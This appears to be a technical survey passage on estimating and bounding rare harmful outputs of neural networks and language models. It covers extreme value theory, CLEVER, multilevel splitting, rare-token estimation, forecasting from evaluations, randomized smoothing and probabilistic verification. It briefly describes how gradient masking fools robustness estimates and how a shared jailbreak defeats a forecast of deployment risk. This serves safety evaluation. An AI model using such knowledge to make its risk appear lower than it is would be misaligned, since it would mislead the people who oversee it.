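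Developers can run many copies of a language model at once, so time is less of an obstacle. But to bound the harm rate at 10⁻⁹ per output, they would need about three billion independent outputs, all of them harmless, and a sufficiently reliable way to tell whether each one is harmful. Butler and Finelli noted that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

Fixing failures as they appear doesn't remove the problem. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command-and-control program that its developers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and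 removing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long period without failures would give confidence that it hasn't.

Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Like the spike in the toy network, such faults barely affect the failure rate but can still determine M.

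## Can a maximum or a very rare failure be estimated from ordinary samples?

A random test that finds no failures limits how common failures can be, but it puts no limit on the maximum M. To learn more from the same number of runs, we have to assume something about the values that the samples didn't reach. We can assume a shape for the upper end of the distribution and extrapolate from the largest values seen, or bias the sampling towards failures and correct for the bias. Either approach can give a good estimate of M or of a tiny violation probability, but neither gives a sound bound.

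### Extrapolating from the largest values

Extreme value theory describes how the largest of many random draws behaves. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, the output of the plain toy network is uniform between 0 and 1. In a batch of 1,000 draws, the largest output is at most y with probability

y^1000 ≈ exp(−1000(1 − y)).

The maxima of many such batches cluster just below 1, typically at about 0.999. Someone who sees only these maxima can fit a curve of the right shape to them and find that it ends at 1, which is the true M, even though no draw reached it.

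The general result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. If the maxima of ever larger batches, suitably shifted and rescaled, settle into a fixed distribution at all, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end a:

P(largest ≤ y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a,

where b sets the spread and c the shape. In the example, a = 1, b = 0.001 and c = 1.

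On the spiked network, a hundred such batches contain 100,000 draws, and about 90% of the time every draw misses the spike. The fit then puts the upper end close to 1 again, although M is 2.3. The maxima match the fitted curve well, so checking the fit doesn't reveal the error.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used the theory to estimate how far a picture must change before a classifier mislabels it. Their score is called CLEVER, and it estimates a Lipschitz constant instead of M itself. The score is the safe radius from a Lipschitz bound, min(g/K, R), where g is the predicted class's lead over another class in raw score and K is the steepest slope of that lead within a distance R of the picture. A theorem guarantees this radius if K is exact. CLEVER estimates K in these steps:

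1. Draw 1,024 random points within distance R of the picture.
2. Compute the length of the lead's gradient at each point and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and use its upper end as K.

Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a standard statistical test, and it passed for nearly all pictures. But the test compares the curve only with the maxima that the sampling found. The theory also applies imperfectly to ReLU networks. Their gradient is constant on each linear piece, so it takes only finitely many values, and the distribution of the maxima doesn't approach any of the three families as the batches grow. This may matter little in practice when the number of pieces is huge.

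An attack gives a more direct check. If it finds a harmful picture at a distance smaller than the CLEVER score, the score is certainly too high. Weng and colleagues found such scores for 15% to 25% of the pictures on the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, depending on the target class, and for at most 4% on two other ImageNet classifiers. They describe the excess as fairly small. Distance in these results is the overall length of the change to the picture. When they instead used the largest change to any one pixel value, no score exceeded the attack's distance. Scores below the attack's distance may also be too high, because a better attack could find a closer harmful picture.

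### The dispute about CLEVER

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary classifier to round each pixel value up to one of 255 levels. The rounding is too fine to remove the classifier's weaknesses, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER treats the network as constant and gives it the highest possible score.

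CLEVER's theorem doesn't cover functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump in the staircase with a short, steep ramp. The theorem then applies and K is enormous, but the samples almost never land on a ramp if the ramps are short enough. For a picture with 3,072 colour values and CLEVER's 512,000 sample points, ramps that fill one part in 10¹¹ of each step leave a 98% chance, in exact arithmetic, that no sample touches a ramp.

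The spiked toy network causes the same failure. About 60% of the time, none of 512,000 points spread over the whole range hits the spike, so the estimate of K is 1 instead of 2,000,001. Around x = 0, with R = 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the score is 1, although the nearest violation is 0.3 away.

Goodfellow also pointed out that CLEVER can't detect when rounding has turned a gradient into zero, so a user who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust.

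Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they intended the score for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can ignore the staircase when computing the gradient, a trick Athalye and colleagues had used to break several defences. Weng, Zhang and colleagues tried this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, using about 100 pictures. For random target classes, the average score was 0.356 without a defence, 0.262 when they rounded the colours coarsely and 0.278 when they compressed the pictures as JPEGs. Neither defence raised the score, and they concluded that their results remedy Goodfellow's concerns.

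The experiment shows that a masking layer need not inflate the score if the user knows about it. Goodfellow had already written that users who know about the problem may get reasonable estimates. His main objection still holds, because the classifier with ramps meets every condition of the theorem, and a user who doesn't know about the ramps has no reason to replace the gradient. Replacing the gradient is also riskier here than in an attack. An attacker checks the result by running the real network on the final picture, while CLEVER computes its score directly from the replaced gradient, with no later check.

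The reply also extends CLEVER to networks with smooth activation functions. Let b be the length of the gradient at the picture and h the largest curvature within distance R. At distance r, the lead is at least

g − br − hr²/2,

which stays positive until r reaches (−b + √(b² + 2hg))/h. One gradient computation gives b, but h is again a maximum that CLEVER has to estimate from samples. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the new score was higher than the old one for 82% of pictures when the target was the runner-up class, and lower for 76% when the target was random. A narrow spike can hide from sampled curvature just as it hides from sampled slopes.

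### Splitting a tiny probability into larger ones

CLEVER never looks for a failure. Adaptive multilevel splitting moves towards one in stages, and estimates the violation probability on the way. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) applied it to image classifiers in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. The method uses a series of rising levels t₁, t₂ and so on up to the threshold t, and the identity

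P(s ≥ t) = P(s ≥ t₁) × P(s ≥ t₂ | s ≥ t₁) × … × P(s ≥ t | s ≥ tₘ₋₁),

where m is the number of levels and each factor after the first is the chance of reaching a level for inputs that have already reached the one before. Nine factors of 0.1 give 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹. A typical run goes like this:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs and compute their scores.
2. Set the first level at the score that the best 10% reach.
3. Discard the other inputs and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
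4. Move each copy around at random, rejecting every move that takes it below the level.
5. Set the next level in the same way, and continue until the level reaches t. The estimate is the product of the surviving shares.

If the 1,000 inputs at each level were independent, each share would have a relative error of about 9.5%, and the product of the nine shares would have a relative error of about 28%. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion draws to measure a probability of 10⁻⁹ that precisely. With 100 moves per copy, splitting needs fewer than a million runs of the network.

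Small errors in the same direction compound when the shares are multiplied. If each of nine shares is estimated as 0.12 instead of 0.1, the product is 5.2 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁹, about five times too high. If each is estimated as 0.08, the product is more than seven times too low.

Bias enters mainly through the random moves in step 4, which are supposed to spread the copies over all inputs above the current level in proportion to how common those inputs are. On the spiked network, the levels rise through 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and the survivors gather at the two ends of the range. When the level is 0.99999, about 6% of the inputs above it lie in the spike, so correctly spread copies would find the violation. But every input between the ends and the spike scores below the level, so short moves can't cross the gap, and a long random jump hits the right part of the spike less than once in a million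 tries. The levels get stuck just below 1, and a tester who gives up at that point reports a probability close to zero, when the true value is 4 × 10⁻⁷.

### Rare next tokens in language models

Splitting relies on small moves, and text has none, because changing a single word can change the model's whole answer. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared other methods on a problem whose right answer they could measure. They used three small language models, with 1, 2 and 4 layers, and eight random sources of text, such as English words, fragments of Python code or hexadecimal digits. Each source draws most of its tokens (words or pieces of words) independently of each other. The task is to estimate the probability that a given target token is the model's top choice for the next token.

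To obtain the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each source and counted how often each output occurred. They then chose up to 256 target outputs per source with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use about 65,536 inputs. In that many random inputs, even the most common targets would appear less than once on average.

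Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the target is more common, and weights each hit by the input's original probability divided by its new one. On the spiked network, we could draw x only between 0.29 and 0.31, where violations are a hundred times as frequent, and divide the measured rate by 100. The result is right on average, but only because we knew that all the violations lie in that interval. If there were a second spike at −0.5, we would never sample it, and the estimate would be too low.

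Wu and Hilton used gradients to choose which inputs to sample. Their method ITGIS treats each position in the input separately, and makes a token more likely at a position if the gradient indicates that it raises the target's raw score. MHIS instead takes a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those that give the target a high score. They adapted MHIS from a program that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training.

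Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) runs the model on ordinary samples, rather than searching for inputs, and records the vector of activations just before the last layer. It splits each vector into two parts, one along a chosen direction and the other containing the rest, and then combines every first part with every second part. This gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors from 65,536 real ones. QLD estimates the probability of the target output as the share of artificial vectors that would produce it.

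For example, suppose the target appears only if both parts are extreme, and each part is extreme in one sample in 10,000. If the parts are independent, the true probability is 10⁻⁸. The samples contain about 6.5 extreme values of each part, so about 43 of the 4.3 billion pairs are extreme, a proportion of 10⁻⁸. QLD chooses parts that are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

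With r as the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss for each estimate was

r − ln r − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.40, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.70. The table gives the average loss over the eight sources. The best constant is the same estimate for every target, and it represents what plain sampling could achieve.

| Model | Best constant | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
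|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and all three methods beat the constant, but the errors were still large. A method would get a loss of 1.48 if every estimate were 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high. The results also varied a lot between sources. On the 4-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for prompts with a fixed pattern, but 2.30 for strings of capitalised code words, compared with 2.49 for the constant.

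Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling works only if it finds inputs that produce the target output. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that leads to a chosen output, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. Other researchers compute estimates from a network's weights without sampling any inputs.

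### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and their methods often returned zero. So before scoring, they replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c for each method and source to minimise the loss. Choosing these values requires the true probabilities of other targets, which a tester outside a benchmark doesn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the methods on the same benchmark without this correction.

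They introduced a family of losses that stay finite at zero. For a true probability p and an estimate e, the loss is the integral of

|t − p| / (t + ε)^α

over all t between p and e, multiplied by p^(α − 2). The multiplication makes the same relative error cost about the same whether p is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The tiny number ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates. For errors of a factor of ten, with ε negligible, the losses are:

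| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 40.5 |

With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is Wu and Hilton's loss. Every member of the family is a proper scoring rule, so someone who knows the true probability gets the lowest loss by reporting it. But an estimator makes errors, and with α = 2 overestimating gives a lower loss than underestimating.

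Parulekar and Liu also brought multilevel splitting to language models. Their method, GA-AMLS, moves activation vectors instead of text, because a vector can change by small steps. It assumes a bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails for the vectors and keeps the best 40% of 2,000 vectors at each level, so it takes about 23 levels to reach 10⁻⁹. It needs 300 to 400 times as much computing time per target as QLD. The average losses were:

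| Model | α | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling performed best in Wu and Hilton's comparison but worst in Parulekar and Liu's. For the rarest targets, the importance sampling methods ITGIS and MHIS often found no input that triggered the target, so their estimates were zero. The size of their losses means little, because a larger ε makes them much smaller. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved its results.

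The ranking of the other two methods depends on α. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from target to target. When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, GA-AMLS performs better on two models and about the same as QLD on the third. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD performs better on all three, by factors of about 5 to 85. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice should depend on the use. A method that tends to overestimate may be better for auditing catastrophic failures, while false alarms matter more in other uses.

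QLD tends to overestimate, but this isn't a reliable safety margin. With α = 2, even an estimate of 1 for a target with a true probability of 10⁻⁹ has a loss of only about 20, so an average loss of 2,017 must come from estimates that were far too low.

The reference values also have errors. A target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the targets with the fewest hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5. GA-AMLS's advantage is mainly in the rarest targets, where the reference values are least reliable.

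All these results are for single tokens and models with at most four layers. Harmful behaviour in a deployed model usually involves many tokens, and the words in a user's prompt aren't independent of each other.

### Forecasting from a small test to deployment

A developer may test a model on thousands of queries and then deploy it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory to forecast how the risk grows from a smaller evaluation set to the scale of deployment. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method starts from each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour when the model answers it repeatedly.

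Suppose that in a test of several thousand queries, the elicitation probability is above 10⁻⁸ for one query in 10, above 10⁻⁷ for one in 100, and above 10⁻⁶ for one in 1,000. Each time the queries become ten times rarer, the probability rises tenfold. If this trend continues beyond the sample, one query in a million has an elicitation probability above 10⁻³. A developer who expects a million different queries would then expect the worst of them to produce the harmful behaviour about once in a thousand answers.

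These measurements contain more information than a count of failures because, even if the model never misbehaved during the test, the rising probabilities would show that some queries bring it closer to misbehaving than others. A tester can calculate even a very small probability of one exact answer by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens, but has to estimate the probability of a broader behaviour. Parulekar and Liu mention work by Angell and colleagues (2026), who change a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the changed model, and use importance sampling to correct for the change.

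The forecast in the example assumes that the pattern continues beyond the rarest queries in the test. If one query in 100,000 contains a jailbreak that works almost every time, a test of a few thousand queries will probably include no such query, and the forecast will be far too low. The forecast also assumes that users send queries like those in the test, which is no longer true when attackers share a prompt that works.

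### Why more samples can't repair a wrong tail

More samples reduce an estimate's random error, but not the error from a wrong assumption about the tail. In the QLD example, each part of the vector was extreme in one sample in 10,000. Suppose that among samples where the first part is extreme, the second is extreme only once in a million. The true probability is then 10⁻¹⁰. But QLD combines the parts as if they were independent, so with more samples its estimate converges to 10⁻⁸, a hundred times too high.

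When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples than the usual 65,536, its results improved at first, then levelled off without matching those of importance sampling. They attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

Parulekar and Liu measured how much of the error was random by running GA-AMLS and QLD five times on each of 264 targets. For each target, the five estimates were close together, even when they were far from the true value. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variation in the error, so averaging more runs would barely have reduced it.

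Changing the assumed tail had a much larger effect. For 12 targets in hexadecimal text, Parulekar and Liu varied how heavy the tails of the assumed distribution were and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. There were none with the heaviest tails, one with their standard setting, six with lighter tails, and eleven with a normal distribution, which has the lightest tails. Letting several activations be extreme together also removed the one such underestimate under the standard setting.

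Only Wu and Hilton's count of the failures in 4.3 billion runs showed which tail worked better. A tester who needs an estimate because no failure has appeared has no such count, and a light tail and a heavy tail may fit the ordinary samples about equally well.

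## What is guaranteed when a proof and sampling are combined?

Sampling can't bound a maximum without an assumption about the tail, but it can bound a probability if the draws are independent. Some methods therefore prove that a worst-case property follows from a bound on a probability, then use sampling to establish that bound. The result covers every allowed input, including one an attacker picks, but it holds only at a given confidence level. Other combinations look similar but support weaker claims, for example about most inputs or about random noise.

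### Randomized smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter start from any classifier f and build a new one from it. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that f picks most often:

g(x) = the most likely value of f(x + e),

where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Let p be the probability that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy of x. If p is above 1/2, g returns the same class for every input closer to x than

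R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Distance here means the overall length of the change, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

To prove this, we look for the base classifier whose p falls fastest as x moves. Moving x by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Among all sets that contain a share p of the cloud, the one that loses most is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its share falls to

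Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which stays above 1/2 as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). If p is 0.9, a move of one σ can lower the share to 61% at worst. The argument assumes nothing about f, so it also works for networks that are far too large for a verifier.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues bound it by sampling:

1. Run f on a few noisy copies of x and take the most common class as the candidate.
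2. Run f on n new noisy copies and count how many get that class.
3. Compute the one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p, at confidence 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, put it into the formula for R. Otherwise, abstain.

The step from p to R is a theorem, and only the lower bound on p is statistical. If that bound is correct, no change shorter than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. With α = 0.001, the bound is wrong for at most 0.1% of pictures on average, or ten in a test set of 10,000. Even when the bound is wrong, the radius may be safe, because f is rarely the worst possible classifier for its p.

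### How the radius grows with more samples

If all n copies get the same class, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001, this limits the radius as follows:

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

A radius of 4σ needs about 218,000 copies, 5σ needs about 24 million, and 6σ needs about 7 billion. The limit applies even if f gives the same answer for every input, in which case the true radius is infinite.

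When some copies disagree, more samples soon add little to the certified radius. If 99% of 100,000 copies get the same class, the radius is 2.29σ, and unlimited samples at the same rate would raise it only to 2.33σ. A larger σ increases the radius without extra samples if p stays the same, but heavier noise makes pictures harder to classify, so p usually falls.

### The certificate covers the smoothed model

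The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original network f. For example, if f is the spiked toy network, with the classes "safe" and "violation", and we smooth it at x = 0.3 with σ = 0.1, a noisy copy of the input lands in the violating strip with a probability of about 3 in a million. All of 100,000 copies are therefore classified "safe" about 73% of the time, and the certified radius is then 0.38. The classifier g does return "safe" everywhere within that distance of x = 0.3, but f violates the threshold at x = 0.3 itself.

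Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which means running f many times for each input and taking a vote. The vote also relies on a random sample, so each answer has its own small chance of being wrong.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by removing the noise with a diffusion model before classifying. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones for changes to every pixel. A radius of 0.5 lets a single colour value move by half its range, but if all 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture move equally, each can move by only a third of one of the 255 steps in its range.

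### Two failures inside a certified radius

A regression model predicts a number, so its smoothed version returns the average of f(x + e). Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, certify that this average stays within a tolerance when x moves. They use two statistics: the variance C of f's output under the noise, and the length G of the smoothed prediction's gradient. For any function with these statistics, a move of length R changes the prediction by at most

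√(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + RG.

The last term is the change that the gradient predicts, and the first term allows for curvature, which the gradient doesn't capture. The certified radius is the largest R that keeps the total within the tolerance. If the output also has known limits, a numerical search replaces the formula and gives a larger radius.

For a network that predicts the rotation of an MNIST digit, with a tolerance of 10 degrees, the average certified radius was 0.210, compared with 0.120 for α-smoothing, the previous leading method. For a model that estimates age from a face, with a tolerance of six years, the averages were 2.152 and 0.817, respectively.

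The statistical guarantee is weaker than in classification, where Clopper–Pearson bounds have the stated confidence at any sample size. Zhang and Frank acknowledge that the intervals they use for C and G are guaranteed to have it only in the limit of many samples.

They also checked the radii with a PGD search on 100 digits, using σ = 0.5. For 18 digits, the search found no failure within a distance of 5, which is far beyond any certified radius. For the other 82, the nearest failure it found was on average 3.4 times as far away as the certified radius. But for two of these digits, the failure was inside the certified radius, in one case at 39% of that radius.

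Zhang and Frank attribute the two cases to sampling error and point out that 2% is less than the 5% expected from 95% intervals. The number of failures is compatible with sampling error, because a certificate that needs two 95% intervals may fail up to 10% of the time. The size of the worse failure is harder to explain this way. An interval that misses the truth usually misses it narrowly, but by the formula above, the calculation must have underestimated the change in the prediction by a factor of at least 2.6.

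The search could also be wrong. A program can only estimate the smoothed prediction by averaging noisy runs, so an apparent failure may be a chance result, especially if the search keeps the most extreme of many estimates. Repeating the certification of both digits with new noise, and averaging many more runs at the two failing inputs, would help distinguish between these explanations. The confidence level alone does not distinguish between them, and the search does not prove that the other 98 radii are correct.

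### PROVEN and random noise

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, kept the original network and replaced the attacker with random noise. They start from a linear relaxation, which gives a sound lower bound on the right class's lead over a wrong class when no pixel moves by more than ε. Let μ be the value of this bound at the unaltered picture and Aᵢ its coefficient for pixel i. In the worst case every pixel moves in the harmful direction, so a proof for all inputs needs

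μ > ε Σ|Aᵢ|.

If the pixels move independently and are equally likely to move up or down, most of their effects cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers, limits the probability that the lead disappears to

exp(−μ² / (2ε² ΣAᵢ²)).

To get this down to 1 in 10,000, μ must be at least 4.29 ε√(ΣAᵢ²). With 784 equal coefficients of size a, that is about 120εa, compared with 784εa in the worst case.

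The actual gain is smaller because μ and the coefficients also depend on ε, and the relaxation gets looser as ε grows. On an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, the average certified ε rose 45%, from 0.0258 to 0.0373. In a smaller test on ten pictures, lowering the guarantee from 99.99% to 5% raised ε only from 0.0352 to 0.0360. This suggests the relaxation was the main obstacle by then, since it gives no guarantee once μ reaches zero.

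Weng and colleagues call the 99.99% a confidence level, but it is a probability over noise. They calculate it from a formula, without sampling, so it has no sampling error. But they gave up protection against an attacker. Between 0.0258 and 0.0373, up to one noise draw in 10,000 may remove the lead, and an attacker can search for that change. The bound covers one wrong class at a time, so the limit for all nine is 9 in 10,000. It does not cover changes that shift many pixels together, such as a change in brightness.

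The results for Gaussian noise are less secure because the linear bound is proven only when every pixel stays within the limit. Weng and colleagues chose the noise's spread so that each pixel stays within it 99.7% of the time, but if the pixels are independent, all 784 do so together only about 12% of the time.

### PT-LiRPA and sampled ranges

Marzari and colleagues' method, PT-LiRPA, uses sampling within the bound calculation. It runs random allowed inputs through the network and uses the smallest and largest value at each neuron as the limits l and u that CROWN needs. Sampled ranges are narrower than IBP ranges, so the resulting lines fit more closely. But a sampled range can be too narrow. If an input takes a neuron outside its range, the ReLU's value is above its upper line, so the final bound may be wrong for that input.

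The paper offers two guarantees. The first uses Wilks's limits and covers a share R of the inputs with confidence ψ. In a network with m neurons, each neuron's range may miss a share (1 − R)/m of the inputs, so all the ranges together miss at most 1 − R. Each range must also hold with confidence ψ^(1/m), so that the product over m independent samples is ψ. This combination is correct, but Marzari and colleagues use Wilks's one-sided formula, and a neuron's range has two ends. With 59 samples, the range from smallest to largest covers 95% of values with only 80% confidence. Reaching 95% confidence takes 93 samples.

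More samples fix that error, but the guarantee is still weak. With the 350,000 samples used in the experiments, the corrected formula covers only about 91% of the inputs at 99% confidence for a network with 2,000 neurons. The same samples support a much stronger claim without any relaxation. If none of the 350,000 outputs violates the property, at most about 1 input in 76,000 does, also at 99% confidence.

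The second guarantee is meant to cover every allowed input. The method widens both ends of each range by a margin, which extreme value theory gives from the spacing of the most extreme samples. If each end is wrong with probability at most p, then all 2m ends for m neurons are right with probability at least 1 − 2mp. This bound holds even if the errors are related, but for 2,000 neurons and 99% confidence, it requires p to be at most 2.5 in a million.

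When a neuron's values are spread evenly up to the end of its range, the margin is (1 − p)/p times the gap between the two most extreme samples. This multiplier is 99 for p = 0.01 but about 400,000 for p = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. For a neuron that passes on an x between −1 and 1, 350,000 samples leave an average gap of about 6 millionths, so the margin at the smaller p would be 2.3, which is wider than the whole range. Marzari and colleagues measured margins that averaged 8.3% of the most extreme value seen, but they used p = 0.01, for which 1 − 2mp is already zero at m = 50 neurons. They state that 1 − 2mp was at least 99% in the comparisons between verifiers.

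The margins also depend on the tail assumption. Suppose we add a last layer to the spiked network, ReLU(g(x) − 1.5), which is positive only if the threshold is violated. About 80% of the time, none of 350,000 samples gives an output of g above 1. The last neuron's input then seems to lie between −1.5 and −0.5. With six neurons and 99% confidence, the margin is only a few thousandths, so the method treats the neuron as always off and concludes that no violation exists. The second guarantee is then false, though the first still holds because the bound is wrong for only one input in 2.5 million.

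Marzari and colleagues recognise that the theory doesn't apply directly to ReLU networks. They propose splitting on every ReLU that can change sign and sampling each linear piece separately, and report that they typically discarded under 5% of samples for lying outside the piece. Such splitting would find the spike, but only one uniform sample in a million lands there. In a large network, splitting every ReLU requires the exponential search that sampling was supposed to avoid.

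The worked example contains a range that is too narrow. One neuron computes 2x₁ + x₂, which has a maximum of 7, but the largest of 10,000 samples was 6.97, and the margin raised this only to 6.99. CROWN's final upper bound of 24.3 was still valid because the slack in the relaxation was much larger than the error. This slack may often keep the bound valid in practice, but the confidence calculation doesn't include it.

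On seven MNIST and CIFAR networks, with ten pictures each, combining CROWN with sampling certified changes that were on average 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as with CROWN alone. Marzari and colleagues also report certified changes up to 3.3 times as large as PROVEN's, but they took PROVEN's figures from its original paper, which used different pictures. On the three-layer MNIST network, their 1.9-fold advantage over PROVEN falls to about 1.45-fold if we compare each method with CROWN on the pictures that method used. Randomized smoothing certified larger changes than their method on one of the CIFAR networks, 0.0063 compared with 0.0047.

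They then added the method to α,β-CROWN. On 24 TinyImageNet questions, the number of "safe" answers rose from 15 to 21, no question was left unresolved, and the total time fell from 1,430 to 426 seconds. On 72 questions about a CIFAR-10 network, "safe" answers rose from 69 to 71. The eight additional "safe" answers are unproven, so they are useful for deciding where to spend more verification time but shouldn't count as certificates.

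### Bounding a probability without sampling

If the question is about a violation probability and the input distribution is known, sampling isn't always necessary. Boetius, Leue and Sutter bound the probability itself by branch and bound. For a single violation probability, the algorithm works like this:

1. Start with the whole input set as one open part, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.
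2. Compute sound bounds on the score in an open part.
3. If every input in the part violates the property, add the part's probability to the lower bound. If none does, subtract it from the upper bound.
4. Otherwise, split the part in two and return to step 2.

The true probability always lies between the two bounds at every stage, so the bounds need no confidence level. If x is uniformly distributed, the probability of a part is its share of the range.

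On the spiked network, linear bounds leave one open part after 20 halvings, so the violation probability is at most 2⁻²⁰, or 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. Sampling would need about 3.1 million draws without a violation to give the same upper bound, and that bound would hold with only 95% confidence. From then on, two parts stay open, one at each edge of the violating strip. After ten more rounds of halving, the upper and lower bounds on the probability are less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, under 0.5% of the true value of 4 × 10⁻⁷. By then the algorithm has examined about 80 parts.

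The computation needed grows quickly with the number of inputs, because open parts have to cover the whole boundary between safe and violating inputs. With one input, the boundary is a few points, but with five, halving the width of the open parts in every direction multiplies their number by about 16 and only halves their total probability. Sampling error depends on n and p but not on the number of inputs.

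Boetius and colleagues prove that the algorithm is complete under mild conditions that rule out ties. Inputs that score exactly at the threshold must have zero probability, or the open parts might never shrink to zero. The true probability must also differ from the limit in the question. If the question is whether the probability exceeds 1% and it is exactly 1%, the bounds could approach 1% forever without answering the question.

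They tested the algorithm on fairness questions from FairSquare, an earlier verifier, such as whether a program accepts applicants from two groups at similar rates. They also used it to bound how often ACAS Xu networks give unsafe advice, and compared it with an earlier method by Marzari and others that relies on Wilks's limits. They report that solving times on existing benchmarks fell from tens of minutes to tens of seconds, and that the algorithm compares favourably even with methods built for narrower problems. The test problems have few inputs.

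## Can a language model's output distribution be bounded soundly?

Boetius and colleagues bound a violation probability by dividing the allowed inputs into parts. The same approach works for a language model's answers to a single prompt, except that a program now divides the possible responses. These form a tree, because the model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random and adds it to the text. It stops when it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities along its path:

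P(t₁t₂…tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁…tₙ₋₁).

The model computes these factors to generate text, so they don't need to be estimated. One run of the network, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every possible next token.

The standard softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero, so the model could in principle write almost anything, and its worst possible response is uninformative. Researchers therefore bound the violation probability p, which for one prompt is the total probability of all responses that violate the property.

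### Three steps on a small tree

Suppose a prompt asks a model for a door code, which is 4821, and a response violates the property if it contains the code. The first forward pass gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.70, "It's" 0.20 and "4821" 0.05, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.05. Every response that begins with "4821" is a violation, so the probability of a violation, p, is at least 0.05.

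The second pass extends "Sorry". The model ends the response there with probability 0.9, so the harmless response "Sorry" has probability 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63, and p is at most 0.37. The third pass extends "It's". The next token is "4821" with probability 0.6, which adds 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12 to the total probability of violations.

| Forward passes | Text extended | Newly settled | Lower bound on p | Upper bound on p | Still open |
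|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0 | 1 | 1 |
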